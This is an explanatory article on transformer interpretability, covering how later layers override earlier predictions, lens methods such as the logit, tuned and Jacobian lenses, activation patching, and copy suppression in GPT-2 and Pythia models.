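# Where in a language model's depth later layers override earlier computation

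## What is a late override in a language model?

A late override occurs when later layers of a language model change the favoured answer after an earlier layer had put a different one ahead. For example, given the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's internal state may favour "Rome" midway through the computation but "Paris" at the end, perhaps because a run of false statements about landmarks came before the sentence. Whether "Rome" ever led matters for monitoring and correcting the model. If it led in the middle, a monitor could in principle read it there, but if it never led, the error began earlier and needs to be corrected somewhere other than the later layers.

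### From tokens to scores

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Nearly all large models are transformers, a network design from 2017. The model first looks up a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in GPT-2 Small (2019) and 48 in GPT-2 XL. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), also called a feedforward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

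The model adds every component's output to the vector already there. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) set out the view of the transformer that most later work adopts, with this running vector, the residual stream, at its centre. For a model with four layers the final vector is

x₄ = x₀ + F₁ + F₂ + F₃ + F₄

where x₀ is the token's initial vector and each F is everything that one layer adds. The sum also splits more finely. Llama 2 7B (2023) has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP, so its final vector is a sum of 1,057 terms, counting the initial vector.

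The model then rescales the final vector, a step known as layer normalization, which also precedes each component inside the stack. Next it multiplies the result by the unembedding, a matrix with one column per token. This yields one score per token, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Only differences between logits affect the output, so adding 1 to every logit changes nothing, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log probabilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) explains that it is also the projection of the stream onto a single direction. Each component's contribution to "Rome" over "Paris" is therefore a single number, and these numbers can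 be added together. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call this calculation direct logit attribution in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

Normalization complicates the sum slightly because it divides by the size of the whole vector, to which all components contribute. Researchers usually fix that divisor at its value in the actual run, so the components' contributions can be added again.

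### Why nothing disappears by itself

Each layer adds its output to the model's residual stream, so a later component can remove an earlier output only by adding its negative. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers and a stream of 512 numbers. They tracked how much of one component's output b remained in the stream a at each later point, using the ratio a·b / ‖b‖². For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio rose to about 1 when the head added its output, stayed near 1 through the second layer, and dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in the third layer added vectors pointing opposite to the first-layer head's output, together removing about 91% of it.

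Janiak and colleagues checked that the removal was a response to the first head by subtracting that head's output from the input that the six heads copy from, changing nothing else. The ratio then stayed at 0.91. They studied only one head in one very small model, so the experiment shows that erasure occurs but not how common it is. The erased vector may be an intermediate result that later layers no longer need, rather than an answer.

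An early contribution can also lose influence in a weaker way. The residual stream grows in magnitude with depth, so each layer's share of it shrinks, an effect that the team behind the Kimi models calls dilution, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Dilution can narrow a lead but cannot reverse it, at least in a model whose normalization adds no constant of its own, because a positive number divided by a positive number stays positive. Reversing the lead requires a contribution in the opposite direction.

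The argument needs amending for some recent models that don't use the plain sum. In the design that Sebastian Raschka describes in *Attention Residuals*, each layer's input is a mixture of earlier outputs, with learned weights instead of the standard fixed weight of 1. A weight near zero almost removes an early contribution from a later layer's input, so no component has to cancel it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) documents an 80-billion-parameter model that uses a block version of this scheme. DeepSeek V4 and V4.1 instead carry four parallel streams. Raschka explains that these models mix the streams at every sublayer and merge them into one before the unembedding. The GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are the basis of much interpretability research, all use the plain sum.

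### A worked example

Suppose a four-layer model has two candidate outputs, "Rome" (right) and "Paris" (wrong). Let d be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", starting at zero, and hold the normalization fixed. With only two candidates, the softmax gives "Rome" a probability of p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

| Layer | Adds to d | Running total | Chance of "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
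| 2 | +2.0 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| 4 | −3.0 | −0.8 | 0.31 |

The override takes place in layer 4, where the total crosses zero. Layer 3 also lowers the total but leaves it above zero, so it does not override "Rome". If layer 4 had added −2.0, the total would have ended at 0.2 and "Rome" would have won narrowly despite the large late push against it. A study therefore can't count overrides just by counting the times a layer pushes against an answer.

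The last column also shows why researchers prefer logits to probabilities for this work. Layer 3's contribution of −0.3 lowers the probability of "Rome" by about two percentage points, but the same contribution would lower it by seven at a running total of zero. A component that takes 3.0 off a lead of 10 leaves the probability at 0.999, so its effect is almost undetectable. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that probabilities can miss components that suppress the correct output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference partly because it can detect them.

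The logit difference has a blind spot of its own. The fall of 3.0 in layer 4 could come from a lower score for "Rome" or from a higher score for "Paris". Add a third token, "London", whose logit stays at zero throughout:

| | "Rome" | "Paris" | "London" | d | Chance of "London" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 3 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.3% |
| Layer 4 lowers "Rome" | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0 | −0.8 | 8.5% |
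| Layer 4 raises "Paris" | 4.2 | 5.0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.5% |

The curve of d is identical in both cases. A later component suppresses an answer when it lowers that answer's score, and displaces it when it raises a rival's score above it, even if the first answer's score doesn't fall. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at each logit separately whenever a difference between logits changes. Even then, "lower" needs a reference point, because logits have no absolute zero. If layer 4 lowered "Rome" by 3.0 and also added 3.0 to every token in the vocabulary, the logit of "Rome" would stay at 4.2, but the probabilities would be the same as in the suppression row. A common remedy is to subtract the average logit of the whole vocabulary first.

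### Probes, ablation and patching

Researchers have no such table for a real model, so they estimate the running totals with techniques called lenses, which turn a middle layer's vector into token scores.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a layer's activations, the numbers in the stream at that point. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle of the network and then declined.

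The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, a probe can score 1.0 and still call every case negative if its threshold is too high.

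Ablation removes a component's output from the sum, or replaces it with an average, to measure what the component contributed. Ablating layer 4 in the example would return d to 2.2 and put "Rome" ahead again. In real networks, other components sometimes compensate for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components restored about 0.7 of what the ablation had removed, so a plain ablation can badly understate a component's normal role. Setting an output to zero also gives later layers an unnatural input, which may disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the question.

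Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one activation with the corresponding saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. The two prompts share their grammar and topic, so patching components that deal only with those should have little effect on the output.

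Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results, because breaking one component has no effect if another can produce the answer alone, and restoring one has no effect if the model needs both.

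Researchers use these tools to answer three separate questions that are easy to confuse: whether the information can be decoded from the layer, whether the model uses it, and which component changed the outcome.

A probe tests only whether information can be decoded. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows a correlation between activations and labels, and gives no evidence that the prediction depends on them. For example, the probes of Lad and colleagues decoded a word's meaning best at the middle layers, where that meaning had not yet narrowed the prediction. The token scores they read from those layers were still spread over many candidates.

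To show that a model uses information in the residual stream, we have to change that information and see whether the output changes too. Tracing the change to a component takes more care, because direct logit attribution can credit the wrong one. Janiak and colleagues gave GELU-4L a prompt that mentioned a cupboard and ended "either on the top or on the", which the model completed with "bottom". The method credited the first-layer head with a push towards "bottom". But when they fed the head unrelated text instead, its apparent push stayed the same, so it could not have been responding to the cupboard. The heads that erase its output were also cancelling much of the push, about 61% on average across a sample of ordinary text. Anyone who looked only at the erasing heads would have mistaken this removal of the first-layer head's output for late suppression of the answer "bottom".

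### Four explanations for one wrong answer

A model may assign final probabilities of 0.69 to "Paris" and 0.31 to "Rome" through suppression or displacement, or without any override.

Prevention means that the context keeps the right answer from taking the lead at any layer. The running totals might then be −0.2, −0.5, −0.6 and −0.8, which ends at the same 0.31. Recognising prevention requires a second run without the misleading context. If "Rome" leads midway in the clean run but never in the misled one, the context acted before there was a leading right answer to override. Ablating the last layer would not put "Rome" ahead, since the total was already negative before that layer.

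In a readout failure, the information reaches the last layer, but the output scores or the decision threshold do not reflect it. Suppose a model judges statements by answering "yes" or "no", and the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" is −0.4 for true statements and −1.6 for false ones. The model always answers "no", although its scores separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. Moving the threshold from 0 to −1.0 makes every answer correct without changing any layer. The information can also lie in directions that have little effect on next-token scores after unembedding. Ferrando and colleagues report such a "dark subspace" in Llama 2.

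A successful probe at the last layer does not by itself establish a readout failure, because a suppressed answer can also leave decodable traces. Distinguishing these cases requires tracking the scores across layers. In both suppression and displacement, "Rome" leads at some middle layer and then loses the lead, and ablating the responsible late component restores its lead. The two differ in how the ablation changes the individual logits, measured against the vocabulary average. Removing a suppressing component raises "Rome", while removing a displacing one lowers "Paris". A layer can also do both, and does so equally if it lowers "Rome" by 1.5 and raises "Paris" by 1.5.

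All of this assumes that the middle-layer readings are accurate. If a lens cannot detect "Rome" at layer 2, an override will look as if "Rome" had been prevented from forming at all.

### Comparing models of different depth

Researchers often give a layer's relative depth, its number divided by the total, because models have different numbers of layers. Layer 12 is the last layer of GPT-2 Small, three quarters of the way through Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers) and a quarter of the way through GPT-2 XL. Lad and colleagues found that neurons that promote specific next tokens become most common at roughly 85% of depth across models with 12 to 48 layers, which is about layer 10 in GPT-2 Small and layer 41 in GPT-2 XL.

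Expressing depth as a fraction of a model's layers is convenient, but two models may not do the same work at the same fraction. Some authors also number layers from 0 and others from 1, which shifts a result in a 12-layer model by eight percentage points. Layer depth is different from token depth, which is how many tokens into a reply the effect of training reaches.

Researchers can also compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a fine-tuned one, which its developers have trained further, for instance to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights but keeps the same stack of layers, so the two models can be compared layer by layer. The older evidence suggests that their internal computations also stay similar. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023)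 trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other developers had made from LLaMA. On a set of assistant conversations, the lens did as well as one trained on Vicuna itself. Ferrando and colleagues likewise cite findings that groups of components keep their function through fine-tuning and mainly get better at it.

Neither result rules out that fine-tuning adds an override of its own. A direct test is to give the same prompt to the model before and after fine-tuning. If "Rome" leads in earlier layers and loses its lead in later ones in both versions, the override existed before fine-tuning. If the reversal appears only in the fine-tuned version, fine-tuning introduced it.

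## How can a prediction be read from the middle of a network, and when does the reading mislead?

The lenses researchers use to estimate a model's prediction partway through the network can be wrong. Researchers identify an override by comparing a reading from the middle of the network with one from the end, so a lens whose errors vary with depth can show a false override or hide a real one.

The three main lenses share one form:

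lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(T(h)))

Here h is the vector at the chosen layer, norm is the model's final normalization and W is its unembedding. The lenses differ in the transformation T and in what researchers fit T to.

| Lens | T(h) | What researchers fit T to |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h | Nothing |
| Tuned lens | Ah + b | The model's final output at the same position |
| Jacobian lens (J-lens) | Jh | The average effect of small changes in h on the final vectors at this position and later ones |

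A, b and J have different values at each layer.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), with GPT-2 XL as the main example. The lens leaves the vector at a chosen layer as it is, which amounts to setting every later layer's contribution to the sum of layer outputs to zero. It returns the token that the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

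Early layers of GPT-2 XL gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, and the model's final answer was usually among the top candidates by the middle layers, but some readings changed late. After "model with 175", from a description of GPT-3, an earlier layer favoured "million" and the model ended on a comma (the actual text continued with "billion"). In a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top candidate only in the very last layers. Such changes would suggest late overrides only if a middle-layer vector means the same thing under the unembedding as a final-layer vector does.

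A model's middle layers need not use the same coordinates as its final layer. nostalgebraist points out that a model could rotate its vector at every layer, keep all the information and produce the same output, while the logit lens returned gibberish. This is unlikely because layers add to the residual stream, which tends to keep the coordinates the same from one layer to the next, and because the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over one big one. The strength of these tendencies varies between models.

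Belrose and colleagues found that the lens works badly in several models from 2021 and 2022. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave no plausible predictions before layer 21, even in a version that runs the model's last layer on the middle vector before unembedding it. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token at more than half the layers was often the input token. For a prompt ending in "the city of", such a lens would rank "of" first. A researcher who counted changes of the top token would record an override at the layer where a city replaced "of", even though no city had been displaced as the top token.

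The lens can also favour some words over others whatever the prompt. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens at a given layer and once for the model's real output. They compared the two averages p (output) and q (lens) by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log₂(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. At 4 bits, the lens's average probability for a token drawn from the model's average output is typically too low by a factor of 16. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although the second model is 75 times larger.

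A bias of this kind can look like an override. Suppose the lens raises the score of "Rome" relative to "Paris" by a fixed amount at layer 20 but not at the last layer. On some prompts that have nothing to do with Rome, "Rome" will then score above "Paris" at layer 20 and below it at the last layer. Comparing a misled run with a clean run at the same layer removes most of the problem, because the bias is present in both.

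### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects both faults. Its vector b approximates what later layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. Its matrix A converts one layer's coordinates to those of the final layer, because Belrose and colleagues found that the vectors' statistics drift steadily with depth.

They kept the model fixed and trained A and b at each layer to minimize the average KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's output. Training started from the logit lens (A as the identity matrix, b as zero) and ran for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of lenses took under an hour on eight GPUs. Because the target was the model's own prediction, right or wrong, training did not reward a lens for learning facts the model lacked. The trained lenses had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better across the models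 they tried, which had up to 20 billion parameters.

Belrose and colleagues also ran two causal checks of whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. In the first, which they named causal basis extraction, they searched a layer for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed a direction by setting the vector's component along it to its average value. They then removed the same directions inside the model, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on lens and model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. The match was looser for directions with almost no effect on the lens, which still changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

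The other check compared the direction of the changes. Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at a layer of Pythia 160M, replaced the vector's components along them with those from an unrelated text, and compared the shift in the lens's probabilities with the shift in the model's. The two shifts agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

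Both checks average over ordinary text. They give good evidence that the tuned lens picks up directions the model uses, but little evidence about an answer that is present at layer 20 and gone by the final layer.

### Does the tuned lens hide discarded answers?

A lens trained to match the model's final output should tend to hide overrides. For a given vector h, the prediction that minimizes the average KL divergence is the mean of the final outputs over all contexts that produce h. Suppose a certain kind of vector at layer 20 favors "Rome", but in nine out of ten such contexts the later layers switch to a confident "Paris". A perfectly fitted lens would give "Paris" a probability of about 0.9 at layer 20, so the reading would not show the override, even though it happens in layers 21 onwards. An affine map (a matrix plus a constant) can't fit perfectly, but training pushes it in that direction.

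Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of their prompts required the model to work out "Mars" on the way to the answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but only in the upper part of the network. On two other sets of prompts, where the next token was a full stop or a line break, the tuned lens recovered almost none of the intermediate words.

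They also found that in the first third of the network the tuned lens's advantage came almost entirely from the constant b. Without it, the lens's readings were nearly identical to the logit lens's. A tuned lens may therefore rank a word first in early layers for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

But "Mars" was never a candidate for the next word, so this is only indirect evidence about discarded answers. Belrose and colleagues tested for them more directly by giving BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models a classification task preceded by wrongly labelled examples, and reading the answers with a tuned lens. Accuracy, corrected for any general bias towards one label, peaked at around 0.4 to 0.45 at an early layer and fell to chance by the output, so the lens did show correct answers that later layers discarded.

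This is probably because wrongly labelled examples are rare in the ordinary text used to train the lens, so the fit had little opportunity to learn the reversal. The argument then holds for overrides that are both common in the training text and predictable from the vector at that layer, but it is much weaker for unusual prompts. If the tuned lens does show a reversal, that is fairly convincing evidence, because the fit tends to hide reversals. For the same reason, the absence of a reversal is only weak evidence that no override occurred.

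### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed the J-lens in July 2026 as a way to correct the coordinates without training a predictor of the output. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in a final-layer vector would change for a tiny change in each number of the middle vector. The table differs from prompt to prompt, so they averaged it:

J = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], with t′ ≥ t

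The average covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, with every position t in each passage and every position t′ from t onwards. Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. In the paper's tests, averaging over as few as ten passages was enough for this lens to beat the other two.

Those tests used six sets of prompts in which the model had to compute a known intermediate word. The J-lens ranked the word higher than the other lenses did on all six, by a modest margin over the logit lens on two and a large one on four. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens's direction for the word also changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction. Through most of the network, however, the J-lens was the worst of the lenses at matching the model's next-token prediction.

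A late override concerns the next token, but the J-lens averages over later positions, so a high score for "Paris" may reflect a tendency to mention Paris somewhere in the coming text. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the method at Anthropic's request in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026). He notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position only mildly outperform the logit lens in these tests, so most of its measured advantage comes from later tokens.

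The J-lens can also partly hide an override. Like the tuned lens, it makes routine suppression harder to detect than rare suppression, but for a different reason. The final vector is the middle vector plus everything that later layers add, h + F(h), so J is the identity matrix plus the average derivative of F. If later layers routinely cancel 80% of the component in the "Rome" direction, J shrinks that direction to a fifth of its size, and "Rome" looks weak at every earlier layer. If they cancel it only after a run of false statements, which is rare in the passages used for the average, J barely changes and "Rome" appears at nearly full strength.

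Nanda offers a reason why derivatives should reveal more than a regression from the middle vector to the final one. A regression captures everything that usually follows when a model processes, for example, basketball, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures the effect of making "basketball" infinitesimally stronger in the middle vector, a change too small to trigger that later processing.

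Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a result that complicates this. Let f(h) be the average of the final vectors from this position onwards. If the middle vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, then under mild conditions

E[∂f/∂h] = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best least-squares regression, so on Gaussian data the two methods would give the same matrix. The J-lens's advantage must then come from the non-Gaussian shape of real activations, or from other differences between the lenses, such as the later positions and the tuned lens's constant. So the derivative itself may explain less of this advantage than Nanda's account suggests.

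Yan and colleagues also measured two sources of error in Qwen3-8B: the curvature that no linear map can reproduce, and the gap between the average derivative and the best regression. Both shrank towards the output, so the J-lens should be least accurate in early layers. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that its readings were mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as roughly 38% to 92% of depth. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers lack interpretable content or hold it in a form that the lens can't decode.

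A single matrix per layer can't fit every context equally well. Yan and colleagues got better readings by averaging only over the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a variant, the J++-lens, that sorts each layer's vectors into eight clusters and averages the derivatives separately within each cluster.

The choice of lens also changes the depth at which an answer seems to appear. *J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens had "spiders" among its top tokens from layer 21, or 62% of depth. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, or 76%. Two studies using different lenses could therefore report depths five layers apart for the same answer in the same model, without an error in either study.

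How much the J-lens adds depends on the model too. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) compares three models told to think of a sport without naming it. In one, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54 at layer 42, where the logit lens returned fragments of punctuation. In another, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word everywhere, but more weakly than the J-lens did.

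### Attempts to reproduce the Jacobian lens

Nanda and two junior colleagues fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 passages. They reproduced the tests on multilingual prompts and misspelled words, and counted the word association test as a success despite low scores. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda says may be due to the team's errors or to a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the direction for the final answer always worked better than swapping the direction for the intermediate one. He suspects that their questions used pairs, such as France and Paris, whose directions are too closely related to tell apart.

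Nanda views the J-lens favourably overall. He would use it in practice instead of the logit lens, mainly to generate hypotheses, but he expects it to miss some concepts and produce many false positives.

The J-lens did worse in an independent test on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, which measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own final prediction on 60 prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the J-lens ranked that prediction lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank was in the thousands at early layers, while the logit lens's ranged from 1 to 43 across the network. In GPT-2 Medium, the J-lens was worse at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other. Fitting it on 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each passage, where GPT-2 has abnormally large activations, improved its average rank at early layers from about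 8,300 to about 400, still far behind the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues had in effect answered this part in their original appendix, where the J-lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the next token. They consider this an advantage, because the directions that best predict the output differ from those that best reveal the computation.

Their answer doesn't cover the other half of the GPT-2 test, which scored the lenses on the few tokens after the immediate next one. The J-lens should have had an advantage there, but it trailed by 8 to 9 nats (natural-log units) in GPT-2 Small, a factor of several thousand in probability. In GPT-2 Medium it trailed by 5 nats one token ahead and by about 7 at five tokens ahead.

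I don't think this refutes the J-lens. The test didn't check whether the J-lens recovers a known intermediate word, which is the main claim made for it, and GPT-2 is the model family on which the logit lens was developed and works unusually well. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and say they don't know how their findings carry over to small ones. But for tracking whether a GPT-2-sized model favors "Rome" or "Paris" as the next token, the logit lens looks like the better choice.

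The same test also shows how a rank score can mislead. When only the largest 1% of the entries in J were kept, the J-lens had the best rank score at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top prediction was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens can score well by always predicting them.

### A false override at the last layer

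Even with a suitable lens, a reading can go wrong because of how the software stores the vectors. Common implementations return a list of vectors, one for each layer, in which only the last has passed through the final normalization. Code that applies normalization and unembedding to every entry handles each layer correctly except the last, which it normalizes twice.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found this error in an earlier version of their work on wrong answers to factual questions. To check it, they compared the top token from their last-layer reading with the model's actual top token on 50 questions per model. With double normalization, the two agreed on 16% to 88% of questions, depending on the model. With single normalization, they agreed on 96% to 100%.

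It may seem odd that a second normalization does any harm, since the vector already has a standard size. The trouble comes from the learned gains. The Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that they studied normalize a vector as

norm(h) = g × h / rms(h)

where rms(h) is the root mean square of the vector's entries and g holds one learned multiplier per entry. Applying the formula twice multiplies each entry by its gain twice. If all gains were equal, the ranking of tokens would not change. With unequal gains, entries with large gains count for too much.

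Suppose a vector has two entries, with gains of 1 and 2. The first normalized entry is the score for "Rome", and the second is the score for "Paris".

| Reading | Vector before normalization | "Rome" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | (2.8, 1.0) | 1.33 | 0.95 |
| Layer 4, normalized once | (3.0, 1.0) | 1.34 | 0.89 |
| Layer 4, normalized twice | (3.0, 1.0) | 1.18 | 1.57 |

Layer 4 slightly strengthens "Rome", and the model answers "Rome", but the faulty code shows "Paris" overtaking it in the last layer. Because the gains are fixed, the error pushes the reading in the same direction on every prompt, so a larger sample would only make the false override look more certain. The false override would also appear where a researcher looking for late overrides expects to find one.

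The usual sanity checks can miss double normalization. In Qwen2.5-3B, the worst case, the doubly normalized scores had a correlation of 0.956 with the true scores across the vocabulary, but the top token matched on only 16% of questions. Most of the vocabulary is irrelevant to any given question, and a few small shifts among the leading candidates are enough to change which token ranks first.

The correction changed some of the conclusions. The earlier version reported that strengthening the right answer in the final vector almost never recovered it in Qwen2.5-3B. In the new version, the same edit made the right first token the top prediction in 90.7% of failures. Ruscio and Thompson caution that they also changed the prompts and the selection of questions, so the extraction error may not explain the whole difference.

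They also withdrew a claim that the decisive contributions came specifically from late layers, because of a separate mistake. The old code had added up components' contributions without running the network with the substituted activations in place. When they ran it that way, the middle layers could restore the right answer too.

### What a claim of late override should pass

Different methods disagree about the middle layers even when the last layer is read correctly. Ruscio and Thompson applied a logit lens, a regression-based version of the tuned lens and a trained probe to the same failures. Each method found the right answer ahead of comparable wrong ones somewhere in the middle layers in 23% to 43% of failures, depending on the model. All three agreed on only 10% to 16%. A probe trained on random labels still flagged 10% to 15%, a rough indication of how often a search through many layers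 finds something by chance.

A claim that later layers overrode an answer is much more credible if it passes these checks:

- **Output match.** The same code, applied to the last layer, reproduces the model's own top token on nearly every prompt. A high correlation between scores is not enough.
- **Baseline.** The answer's lead in the middle is larger than its usual lead at that layer on unrelated prompts.
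- **Fair rivals.** The competing answers are of the same type and about as common, and the search covers the same layers for all of them.
- **A second lens.** A lens fitted in a different way shows the reversal on the same prompts, and not merely at a similar overall rate.
- **The last layer's role.** The authors state whether their lens includes the model's last layer. Gurnee and colleagues fit their default J-lens to the layer before it, so a gap between their lens and the output can include that layer's ordinary work.
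- **Intervention.** Ablating or patching the later component in a running network brings the earlier answer back.

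## Why do later layers write against earlier ones in ordinary text?

Later layers write against earlier ones even when nothing in the prompt is misleading, because training to predict text penalizes overconfidence. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 0.90 and could raise that to 0.99, which would shrink the probability of every other word to a tenth of its previous value. The change would reduce the loss by about 0.1 nats if the word is right, but increase it by 2.3 nats if the word is wrong. It therefore lowers the average loss only if the word is right more than 24 times as often as it is wrong. A component that lowers the leading candidate's probability can thus improve the model's predictions overall, even if that candidate is usually right.

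In ordinary text, the evidence for this kind of suppression is much stronger than for late overrides, in which another candidate becomes the top prediction.

### Copy suppression

The best-understood case is a single attention head in GPT-2 Small. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7, which is head 7 in layer 10. Both numbers start from 0, so the head sits in the eleventh of the model's 12 layers. They illustrate its work with the unfinished sentence "All's fair in love and":

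1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred, in this case "love".
2. L10H7 attends from the last position back to the earlier "love".
3. It adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love".

As a result, other words gain probability, including the correct one, "war". Repeating an earlier word is often a good guess because names and topics recur, but heads that copy can also repeat a word where it makes no sense, or copy false labels from a prompt.

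An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and attends where the two match. McDougall and colleagues used L10H7's weights to check what it matches. They used the residual stream direction that represents predicting a given token as the query, and the tokens as they appear in the text as the keys. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the prediction of a token matched that same token better than any other. They also found that for 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose predictions it lowers most.

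To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they stripped it of everything else. The stripped head could only lower the token it attended to, and only if that token was among the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They then compared it with a fully ablated head:

share explained = 1 − D(stripped) / D(ablated)

D is the average KL divergence between the outputs of the intact and altered models. On a replication of GPT-2's training text, the share was 76.9%. The rest may be other behaviour, or copy suppression that the stripped version fails to reproduce.

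L10H7 also lowers the score of a copied word when that word is correct. If a prompt says that John and Mary went shopping and ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", earlier heads copy "John", the correct answer, and L10H7 lowers its score. Researchers who had studied only this task knew L10H7 as a head that pushed towards the wrong name. But McDougall and colleagues note that the effect is too weak to change the model's top prediction, so it isn't an override.

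It is less clear why training produces such heads. L10H7 reduces GPT-2 Small's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it, which fits the argument from the loss. McDougall and colleagues caution that better calibration could be a side effect, and that the head may have formed to correct naive copying. They also consider the fact that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. This gives every token a tendency to predict itself, which a later head might need to cancel. But Pythia models, which use separate matrices, also show copy suppression, though it is weaker, so the shared matrix can't be the whole explanation.

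### Copying forms before suppression

If suppression corrects copying, copying should appear first in training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found this order in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers released snapshots from throughout training. The study used prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

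Early in training, the models scored the repeated name, "John", higher than the right one. At step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia 160M scored the right name higher on only 31.7% of prompts, below the 50% expected by chance. Its general text prediction improved steadily over the same period, with the loss on a fixed sample falling from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the wrong preference to a set of heads that copied the repeated name. When they replaced those heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the logit difference between the right and the repeated name rose by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. When they changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name, which is good evidence that the heads copy whatever name is there.

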